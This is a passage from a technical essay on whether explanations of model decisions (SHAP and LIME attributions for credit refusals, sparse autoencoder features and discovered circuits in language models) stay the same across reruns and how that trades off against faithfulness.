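| Sufficiency | Keep only the stated reasons | The score stays high | Mean |
| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked features step by step | The score is high early on | Mean |
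| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Disturb all the other features | The score barely moves | Mean |

Shanklin and colleagues read the eight measures as sharing one idea of accuracy but testing different claims. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it, and readers can't tell which from the list alone. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure has to depend on the setting in which people use the explanation. This is hard to reconcile with Bove and colleagues' view that checking faithfulness is a purely technical task, which developers can do without involving users. If the right test depends on what readers take the explanation to claim, developers need to know something about those readers before choosing a test.

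### Whether an unsettled standard can come first

In the diagnostic example, the setting does determine which measure to use. A clinician who suspects that someone misread the scan wants to know whether the diagnosis would hold without the scan. Comprehensiveness measures this, and its value of 0 means that the score would not change. A clinician who asks whether the scan alone would support the diagnosis needs sufficiency.

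Credit refusals are harder because the setting justifies only some of the choices involved in selecting reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show this for a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. A refusal notice explains why the lender did not approve the application, so the procedure should compare the applicant with one close to the approval line. But the setting does not determine how to treat reasons that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, and if the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice gives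 the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each reason by the effect of correcting it alone would work in this case but fail in others. In the diagnostic model, correcting either the scan or the blood test alone changes nothing, so that rule would credit neither. Appealing to the setting therefore narrows the choice of measure but does not always settle it.

Reproducibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, though someone still has to decide whether the numbers, their order or only the top reasons must match. After that, anyone with the software can check the result by running it again. This makes reproducibility easy to enforce, but not more important than faithfulness.

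An incomplete standard can still rule out bad explanations. In the diagnostic example, high blood pressure never does better than another reason on either measure. More generally, if adding a feature never lowers a model's score, a single reason that the model ignores cannot do better than another single reason on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. A hospital can reject such an explanation, however stable it is, before deciding which measure is best. This justifies putting faithfulness ahead of reproducibility in the worst cases, such as the explanation that always points to the lungs when the model relies on the label.

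The hypothetical lender's two lists are a close case. The wrong list scored better than the correct one on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, so whether it is less faithful depends on what the notice claims. The lender could also choose whichever measure makes its explanations look best, much as it could choose a convenient seed. It should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results and publish it with the justification, so outsiders can examine both.

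If well-justified measures of faithfulness still rank different explanations highest, neither explanation is clearly more faithful, and the lender loses little by adopting one rule and applying it every time. The faithfulness-first view is then close to the moderate position of Visani and colleagues, who set a minimum for faithfulness and then make the explanation as stable as they can. The two sides still disagree about how high the minimum should be and whether a lender may set one before justifying the measure.

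## Views that reject the choice

A lender has to weigh reproducibility against faithfulness only if it issues a single list of reasons and its explanation method uses random sampling. Some researchers would report how the reasons vary over many runs instead of issuing a single list, while others would avoid random sampling by using models and algorithms that give the same explanation every time.

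### Reporting how the reasons vary

Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting one SHAP run as the explanation. They recommend running SHAP several times and summarising the results. For Alice's refusal, they ran it five times with newly drawn background records and noted each feature's attribution and rank.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
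|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

Hwang and colleagues put a feature in the "stable core" if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, a threshold they offer only as an illustration. Alice's stable core is empty. The median applicant in the same data has a stable core of three features, so such a report would often give the usual three reasons and would flag cases like Alice's.

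The summary can be reproducible even though single runs are not. The model, the application and the sampling settings determine how often each feature reaches the top three in the long run, and the observed frequencies approach those values as runs accumulate. Five runs are too few for this. If a feature reaches the top three half the time, its observed frequency has a standard error of 22 percentage points after five runs and 5 after 100. On a larger credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to do one run for each of 9,000 applicants on a single graphics processor, or just under ten seconds per applicant. At that speed, 100 runs for one applicant would take 16 minutes. A lender could do that for a disputed refusal but probably not for every application.

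How often a reason appears among the top two can mislead, even after enough runs for the frequency to settle. Suppose the hypothetical lender uses one random order per run. The short credit file is in the top two every time, while low income and low savings each appear half the time. The short file therefore looks like the most dependable reason, although it has the smallest Shapley value. The average attributions are more accurate, because they approach the correct values of 2 for low income, 2 for low savings and 1.7 for the short file. But averaging the runs amounts to sampling more orders, so if random error is the only problem, the lender should pool its runs into a better estimate before it reports any frequencies.

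But more sampling cannot break a tie, such as the one between low income and low savings. With 1,000 orders per run, nearly every run returns the right two reasons, but each comes first in about 49% of runs. An accurate explanation would report that the two are tied.

### Intervals from a single run

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which estimate the uncertainty from one run. Both methods start in the usual way, by altering the input at random, running the model on each altered input $z$ and giving the result a weight $\pi_x(z)$. They then assume that each output $y$ is a linear function of the features present plus a random error:

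$$y=\phi^\top z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, and the error has a larger variance for altered inputs with less weight. The methods start from a deliberately vague assumption about $\sigma^2$ and use Bayes' rule to turn the observed outputs into a probability distribution over $\phi$. This distribution is centred on the attributions that ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP would report from the same samples. The software then draws many sets of attributions from the distribution, and the range containing the middle 95% of a feature's draws is its 95% credible interval.

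If the assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the interval contains the attribution the method would reach with unlimited samples. The interval covers the error from drawing too few altered inputs, but not the error from describing a complicated model with a linear function. A separate estimate, based on $\epsilon$, covers that misfit. Slack and colleagues show that as the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink to zero while the error term settles at the remaining misfit. A very narrow interval can therefore surround an unfaithful attribution. BayesSHAP's intervals also treat the background records as fixed, so they leave out the variation from redrawing them.

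Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and checking how often they contained the value obtained from 10,000. On the German Credit data, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained that value 96.9% of the time and BayesSHAP's 89.6%. The BayesSHAP intervals were somewhat too narrow, missing the value about twice as often as they should.

The intervals also show how much more sampling a case needs. After a first batch of $S$ samples, the number still to draw is approximately

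$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2}-S$$

In this formula, $s^2$ measures how badly the linear function fits the first batch, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The user chooses $W$, which Slack and colleagues call the width of the interval, although in the formula it is the distance from the attribution to either end. If a first batch of 100 samples gives $s^2=0.02$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$, an interval of plus or minus 0.05 needs about 246 samples in total. Halving the interval to plus or minus 0.025 takes four times as many, about 983.

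When Slack and colleagues applied a formula for the number of samples an explanation needs to images of the handwritten digit 4, the results ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the least demanding level of certainty and up to 20,000 for higher ones. A lender that used the same number for everyone would take more samples than necessary for some applicants and give others unreliable reasons. It could instead set the precision and let the number of samples vary.

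*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports uncertainty and faithfulness side by side, though for a model's overall behaviour rather than a single decision. It uses SHAP to select the most important features and fits a linear function of those features to the model's outputs. The table gives an interval for each coefficient and the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear function reproduces. The intervals take the selected features as given, so they don't cover the possibility that another sample would have led to a different selection. For a refusal letter, which names only the top few reasons, that possibility matters most.

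### Fitting a distribution into a letter

A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons, and most applicants have no training in statistics. Alice can do little with being told that her credit history ranked between third and eleventh. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to explain such variation to non-experts. Slack and colleagues ran a study with 31 people, but the participants had backgrounds in computer science. They were asked to recognise digits after the software had hidden the parts it rated most important, not to interpret an interval.

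One reply is that the applicant doesn't need to see the distribution. The lender can keep it on file for auditors and use a fixed rule to write the letter from it, such as naming every feature that ranks in the top three in at least 80% of runs. If too few features qualify, the lender can draw more samples or have a loan officer review the case before sending the letter. This seems workable, but the 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a lender that could adjust it for each applicant could again choose convenient reasons.

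Grouping tied features under one reason is a better reply where the features belong together. If the hypothetical lender treats low income and low savings as one reason, a single random order is enough. The pair always gets 4 and the short file always gets 1.7, because only the split of credit within the pair varied randomly. The grouped list is exact and identical on every run, and it can show the applicant that the two problems counted together.

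Grouping would help Alice less, because her two lists had no reason in common. Suppose the lender combined credit history and existing credits as "credit record", savings and the checking account as "account balances", and credit amount and length as "the loan requested". Both lists would then include her credit record, but one would also give her account balances and the other the loan requested.

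Groups of features can be too vague to act on, and a lender that doesn't want to mention income could hide it under "financial circumstances". A large group may also outrank a more important single reason because it adds up the contributions of many features. The lender should therefore define the groups before it sees any results and keep them narrow enough that an applicant would know what to check. Even then, a letter that gives only a few reasons has to leave others out. Reporting a distribution lets an auditor see the cut-off, but someone still has to decide where to set it.

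### Models that people can read directly

A lender can avoid sampling by using a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard that adds up points or a short decision tree. The hypothetical lender's model is this simple. Anyone can work out the score by hand, and the model's two rules fully describe the computation. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Slack and colleagues, for example, say that opaque models are often more accurate, more flexible and easier to use. But if a readable model predicts defaults just as well, the lender has little reason to accept an approximate explanation of an opaque one.

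A readable model still does not determine which reasons go in the letter. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 of 50 possible points for income and 5 of 25 for savings. Compared with the maximum, the applicant lost 30 points on income and 20 on savings, so income is the main reason. If the average applicant scores 25 on income and 20 on savings, this applicant falls short of the average by 5 and 15 points, so savings is the main reason. Both comparisons describe the scorecard accurately, and both give the same result every time.

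### What exact calculation settles

Many lenders use models that combine hundreds of decision trees, which are too large to read but still allow exact Shapley values. TreeSHAP computes these values one tree at a time and adds the results, which works when the model's output is the sum of its trees' outputs. Within a tree, each final prediction depends only on the features along the path that leads to it, perhaps six out of thirty. The original algorithm keeps a running count of subsets by size as it moves down each path, so it never has to list or sample them. Two runs on the same tree model with the same settings give the same values, and those values are correct for the chosen definition. TreeSHAP does not work for neural networks, but with few enough features a lender can go through every subset instead. When Hwang and colleagues did this on a medical dataset with eight features, using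 all the training records as background, the disagreement they counted between runs fell to approximately zero.

Exact computation removes random error but doesn't determine what it means for a feature to be absent. Hwang and colleagues call this a modelling decision, not merely a choice of numerical approximation. One common version of TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background records. The other follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an absent feature, and weights each branch by the share of training records that followed it.

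The difference can change the reasons in a letter. Suppose the lender has 100 past applicants. Forty have both low income and low savings, ten have only low income, ten have only low savings, and forty have neither. Forty of the 100 have a short file. The lender's model is now two small trees, one for the income and savings rule and one for the short file. For the applicant with all three problems, the exact values are as follows.

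| Treatment of absent features | Low income | Low savings | Short file | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in from past applicants | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.02 | Income and savings |
| Weight the branches, with income asked first | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.02 | Income and short file |
| Weight the branches, with savings asked first | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.02 | Savings and short file |

All three lists are perfectly reproducible, but no reason appears on all of them. The trees behind the last two rows produce the same score as each other for every applicant, and differ only in which question comes first. That order has no effect on the decision. Someone could still defend these values by arguing that the order is part of the computation, but an applicant who wants to know what led to the refusal is better served by the version that fills in absent features. That version does not settle which past applicants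 to use for the comparison.

A lender could combine exact calculation with distributional reporting by computing the values under every treatment it considers defensible. It could safely state the reasons that appear every time. If the reasons changed from one treatment to another, the lender would know that the treatment was the cause, not sampling, and that more computing time would not help.

### A language model built from named concepts

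Language models are far too large to read and have no equivalent of TreeSHAP. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, therefore built the explanation into the model itself. Their Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked words. To train it, they first had software label more than a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, with over 33,000 concepts that people can recognise. Just before the output, the model has to express its internal state as a sum of three parts: the named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that it learns for itself, and a remainder. The score $s_y$ of each possible output token $y$ then splits exactly:

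$$s_y=(n+u+r)\cdot w_y=n\cdot w_y+u\cdot w_y+r\cdot w_y$$

Here $n$ is the part made of named concepts, $u$ is the part made of unnamed concepts, $r$ is the remainder, and $w_y$ holds the output weights for $y$. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each score. The software reads their contributions directly from the computation, so there is no sampling error.

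The design also provides a principled way to represent a missing word. To find which words in the prompt mattered, Madsen and colleagues compare each word with the model's mask symbol, which the model has seen throughout training and learned to treat as missing information. Blank or random replacements would give the model inputs unlike any in its training.

Four measures test the concept part of the design: whether the model detects the right concepts, whether the named and unnamed concepts carry separate information, how much of each score the concepts account for, and whether each named concept favours words that fit its name. In the version trained to follow instructions, concepts account for 89% of the size of the scores, and another language model rates the fit of the names at 3.81 out of 5. But the 89% includes the unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much a person could understand.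 The overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose during instruction training. None of the measures tests the attributions to words in the prompt.

Madsen and colleagues also added a concept to the model's internal state and checked whether the text changed to match. On a scale from 0 to 2, the presence of the concept averaged 0.03 without the intervention and 1.07 with it, which is good evidence that the concepts affect the output. The score with the intervention rose to 1.25 after further training that included practice at responding to such interventions. The quality of the text was only 1.06 out of 2. The test also cannot show that a concept's name covers all the information the concept carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. A model used for lending could hide a protected characteristic in the same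 way, and the exact sum would not reveal it. The sum also does not explain how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts.

The concept layer's effect on performance is hard to isolate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged about 58%. Those models used between two and sixteen times as much computing power, so the concept layer does not explain the whole gap. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaged about 45%. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and concluded that the performance loss does not grow as models get larger. That comparison is fairer, but the layer made up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

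The remainder is a clearer case of a trade-off, in which Madsen and colleagues gave up some of the explanation for performance rather than reproducibility. Without the remainder, every score would have had to pass entirely through the concepts, but they kept it because removing it in a smaller-scale trial reduced the model's capability too much.

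## How much feature attributions vary when they are run again

Repeated runs and specially built models are worthwhile only if single explanations often disagree. Alice's two lists had no reason in common, but her case is extreme. Hwang and colleagues compared the five rankings of her features with computer-generated sets of rankings, made by lightly scrambling one common order. Only 0.2% of the scrambled sets disagreed as much as hers did. For the median applicant in the same data, the figure was 68%.

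### How often the top three reasons change

To find out how common such changes are, Hwang and colleagues used four datasets: German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients), ACS Income (45,960 people in a US census survey), and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). On each dataset they trained five kinds of model: a single decision tree, two kinds that combine many trees, a simple neural network, and FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the design behind language models to tables. They then explained each model's prediction five times for every person in a held-out fifth of the data, drawing 100 new background records each time, a number SHAP's own tutorials often use. The model and the person stayed the same across the five runs, so this is a test of reproducibility.

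Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each person. The main measure is the top-3 Jaccard distance between the sets $A$ and $B$ of features with the largest attributions in the two runs:

$$D(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The distance is 0 if both runs pick the same three features in any order. It is 0.5 if one feature changes, 0.8 if two change, and 1 if all three do.

To judge whether a distance is large, Hwang and colleagues generated pairs of randomly perturbed copies of a common ranking of the features. The probability of a copy with $m$ pairs of features in reversed order was proportional to $q^m$. They tried $q$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and used the lowest average distance between copies as the baseline. For German Credit, the baseline is 0.298 and the smallest possible distance above zero is 0.5, so "above baseline" means only that at least one of the top three features differed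 between two runs.

The table gives the results for FT-Transformer with background records drawn at random.

| Dataset | People explained | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

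On German Credit and Diabetes, the top feature was nearly always the same, and most of the changes came lower in the list. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed at least once over the five runs for 67.7% of borrowers. Longer lists changed more often on German Credit, where the top two features differed in 14.3% of pairs and the top five in 45.7%, averaged over four ways of choosing the background records. That pattern did not hold on Give Me Some Credit, where the top two differed in 52.6% of pairs, slightly more often than the top three.

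Results also depend on the model and the choice of background. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three ranged from 10% to 65% across the five kinds of model and three ways of drawing records. One of these ways, *compress then explain*, selects records that together resemble the full training data. For FT-Transformer, it reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the records with cluster averages makes runs agree much more, but often on reasons that differ from those found using the full training data.

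Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model showed the reverse. Alice's prediction counts as confident, because the model put her probability of being a bad credit risk at 0.94, but her explanation may still vary. A lender therefore cannot use the model's confidence to decide which explanations to check.

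### Why the attributions barely move while the ranking changes

A more obvious measure of disagreement is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences). By this measure, the explanations look very stable. With 100 background records, the share of pairs above the baseline rounds to 0% for every dataset and model.

Both results can hold because many attributions are close in size. Alice's median attributions were 0.042 for credit amount, which ranked third, and 0.038 for credit history, which ranked fourth. If another run lowered the first by 0.003 and raised the second by 0.003, they would swap places. The distance between the two lists would be only about 0.004, but the third reason in the letter would change and the top-3 Jaccard distance would be 0.5.

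The choice of baseline exaggerates the contrast. For distances, Hwang and colleagues imagined two random explanations, $X$ and $Y$, that divide a total of $T=0.4$ among the features. About a third of the features together receive 60% to 80% of the total on average. If $m_i$ is the average share of feature $i$, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2=\frac{2T^2\,(1-\sum_i m_i^2)}{1+\kappa}$$

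where a larger $\kappa$ makes the two explanations more alike. The threshold is the smallest square root of this quantity over a range of plausible settings, which comes to about 0.125 for the ten features of Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, single runs differed on average by 0.006 to 0.010 from explanations that used the full training data as background, so two runs were at most about 0.02 apart on average. The attributions would have to move six times as far to count as unstable, while a single swapped reason is enough on the other measure. The plain frequencies of changed reasons are more informative than either comparison with a baseline.

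If the third and fourth reasons contribute almost equally, naming either one is about equally accurate, so a lender would lose little faithfulness by fixing the seed to make the runs agree. Near-ties do not excuse every change, however. Alice's attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, far more than the gaps between her features. Hwang and colleagues reported average attributions rather than the gaps within each person's explanation, so their data do not show how many of the changed reasons on Give Me Some Credit were near-ties.

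### What the reruns changed, and the cost of steadier results

Hwang and colleagues caution that redrawing the background records may not account for all the variation, because the seed did not fully control which subsets of features Kernel SHAP sampled. This matters most for German Credit, the only one of the four datasets with too many subsets for Kernel SHAP to cover them all. Using all 790 of its training records as the background removed the background sampling, but the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Those changes must have come from the sampling of subsets.

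The sampling problem grows with the number of features. On a 278-feature dataset of heart-rhythm patients, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38%. The 1,024 subsets sampled are a negligible fraction of those possible with 278 features.

Using more background records reduces the variation. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19% for FT-Transformer. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of records, one run over the 9,000 test borrowers would take 16 days instead of 24 hours. But a lender has to explain only its refusals. At the same rate, each refusal would take about two and a half minutes to explain, so one processor could handle roughly 560 a day.

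These figures don't apply directly to a lender that uses tree models. Hwang and colleagues used the same sampling software for every kind of model to keep the comparison fair, but the lender could use TreeSHAP, which doesn't need to sample subsets of features. Its reruns would then agree if it kept one background set for every applicant.

### LIME's seed noise

LIME draws its own random samples, so its explanations can vary even when the model is fixed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures this variation, so it also tests reproducibility. The model combines 200 decision trees and uses 12 features to predict whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the model's predictions for 120 people three times with Kernel SHAP and five times with LIME, changing only the random seed.

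To compare the methods, Patel scaled each explanation so that the sizes of its attributions added up to 1. The share given to age typically changed by 0.0009 between two Kernel SHAP runs and by 0.0044 between two LIME runs, about five times as much. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Each method ran at its own settings rather than with the same amount of compute, so the comparison does not show that LIME would remain noisier with more compute.

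Patel also found a median top-three overlap of 1.00 for both methods, meaning that the typical pair of runs gave the same three features. A median of 1.00 only requires at least half of the comparisons to agree completely, so it does not necessarily mean that these explanations were more stable than those for Give Me Some Credit. All four of Hwang and colleagues' FT-Transformer results would also have a median of 1.00, including the one in which 49% of pairs disagreed. The two studies also varied different things. Patel changed the seeds that control which subsets Kernel SHAP draws, while Hwang and colleagues redrew the background records.

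LIME's rankings were fairly steady even though its linear function did not fit the model closely. The function's median $R^2$ was 0.545, so it accounted for little more than half of the variation in the model's outputs for nearby inputs. Visani and colleagues required an $R^2$ of 0.9 in their medical example.

### When the model is trained again

Hwang and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed when they retrained the model with only the training seed changed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, but on the two large ones, redrawing the background changed them more. One plausible reason is that models trained on a few hundred records can differ more from one another. If so, a lender with plenty of data would make its explanations more stable by improving the background sample than by making training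 steadier.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) looks more closely at which features change rank. Lin and Wang trained 100 models to predict defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well. For each model, they ranked the 79 features by the sum of their absolute SHAP values across customers.

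The features at the top and bottom hardly moved. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and the least important feature came last every time. Middle-ranked features moved most. One of them, which records whether a customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Despite this movement, Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.9775 overall.

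The result is reassuring for a summary of the whole model but less so for a letter explaining why one applicant was refused. Adding up attributions over thousands of customers cancels much of the variation in individual explanations, and Lin and Wang did not measure that variation. A feature that ranks 30th overall can also be the main reason for refusing a particular applicant. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model.

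Some evidence on individual decisions comes from text classification. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained a French language model with different random seeds to distinguish opinion articles from news. They explained its predictions by tracing each word's contribution back through the network's layers. The trained models were about equally accurate, but their explanations varied, even for articles on which the models agreed. A simpler, readable model based on linguistic features reached the same solution every time, so its explanations never changed, but it was slightly less accurate.

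Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran a much broader test, although it does not measure reproducibility or stability under retraining in the sense used here. They randomly split each dataset into training and test records 100 times, so each model learned from different data. They then compared the overall importance of features across the splits, using 14 importance measures, including Shapley values. They left out LIME because it explains only single predictions.

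The importance rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. One method shuffles each feature in turn and measures how much accuracy drops. On one DNA dataset, this method scored above 0.9 for agreement when applied to a random forest, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all datasets, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings.

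The unstable rankings in these results may still be correct. They may reflect *model multiplicity*, in which many equally accurate models reach their outputs differently. If a lender forced explanations to stay the same across such models, it could hide a real change in how it makes decisions.

### Features found inside a network

Feature attributions describe how inputs affect a model's output. Other methods try to identify what a neural network computes internally. One of them, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A single one of these numbers often responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

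$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ records how strongly each entry is active, and $\sigma$ sets most of its values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few entries active. Researchers also call these entries features and name each one, for example "adverbs of frequency", by looking at the texts that activate it.

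The autoencoder starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it with another seed and check whether it learns the same features. Only the autoencoder changes between runs, while the model under study stays the same, so this tests reproducibility.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders one to one so that their average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity within its pair was at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. On the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, smaller autoencoders shared 42%. Even among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in one appeared in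 none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to word fragments. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder could easily miss such a feature and conclude that the model did not represent it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the missing features matter. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, using the same data in the same order. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Features matched more easily than in Paulo and Belrose's test, because the comparison used only decoder weights and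 several features could match the same one.

The features that rarely returned were less important and typically responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing these features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as recurring features.

As a group, the rare features covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, so their instability was not pure noise. Different autoencoders may describe that region with different features, much as two people can draw different axes on the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Fixing the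 seed would make an autoencoder give the same features on every run, but its choice of axes would be just as arbitrary, so it would be more faithful to report the plane itself.

The design of the autoencoder also affects how often features return. The table compares four designs with similar numbers of active features.

| Design | Features active at once | Variation in activations reproduced | Features that nearly always return | Features that almost never return |
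|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Several activity limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold per feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs whose features return more often reproduce less of what the network computes, so here greater reproducibility comes with lower faithfulness. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off. They pooled features from several autoencoders, used the features that returned most often as the starting point for a new autoencoder, and trained it briefly. The new autoencoder had more stable features and reproduced nearly as much of the variation, but the method requires computing time to train the other autoencoders first.

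Checking whether features recur across training runs can also expose meaningless explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared under another seed. Software that writes and scores feature descriptions still scored many of them highly. A plausible description was therefore weaker evidence of real structure than a feature's reappearance.

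Results can vary widely in vision models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) sampled 640 features in each of three settings. In one setting, only 50 passed the paper's test of carrying over to all four other seeds, compared with 211 and 368 in the other two. The features that passed usually accounted for more of the network's activity than random sets of the same size.

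### Circuits found by automated search

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. A common test case is completing a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave the key to" with the right name. To find the circuit, software runs the network on a normal input $x$ and on a corrupted version, for example with the names changed. It then replaces the signal on one connection $e$ with its value from the corrupted run and measures the change in the output $Y$:

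$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,\,M_e(x)\bigr)$$

Here $M_e$ is the signal on the connection. The software averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the connections that matter most. Even a small version of GPT-2 has more than 32,000 connections, so most searches estimate the scores from gradients instead of testing every connection.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such a search on 100 resampled sets of prompts, using GPT-2 and two versions of a larger Llama model. Only the search data changed, much as SHAP's background records change between runs. Two circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561, where 1 means identical. At 100 connections each, they would share about 72. Circuits were less stable in the larger models. The average circuit also gave a different answer from the full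 network on 44% of inputs, so many of the circuits were neither reproducible nor faithful.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum similarity of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Much of the instability arises before the software selects any connections. Even when the researchers calculated a connection's importance exactly, it varied between inputs by about half its average. Gradient estimates of importance often varied by more than their average.

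A search can fail to be reproducible in the strict sense, giving different results even when the prompts stay the same. ACDC, an older method that researchers usually regard as deterministic, works backwards through the network and removes connections that seem unimportant. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited components within each layer, and the method found substantially different circuits.

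Different circuits can still have similar effects. *CircuitSteer* (2026) resampled the examples used to search for a circuit in Gemma-2-2B, another small language model, and found a similarity of 0.58 to 0.77 between the two circuits' connections. The directions it then built from each circuit to change the model's behaviour were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. Similar directions are enough for steering the model, but not for an auditor who wants to know which components produced an output.

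Better search methods can improve agreement between circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a revised scoring method whose circuits agree across resampled data at least as well as a standard method's and are comparably faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search under 1,000 random deletions and keeps only the components that appear often enough. On 100 classes of images, the resulting circuits had an average similarity of 0.973 across 40 seeds. The method achieves this partly by leaving out borderline components, much as Hwang and colleagues' stable core leaves out reasons that appear only some of the time.

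Two analysts can reach different conclusions even when each one's reruns agree. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements differed. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

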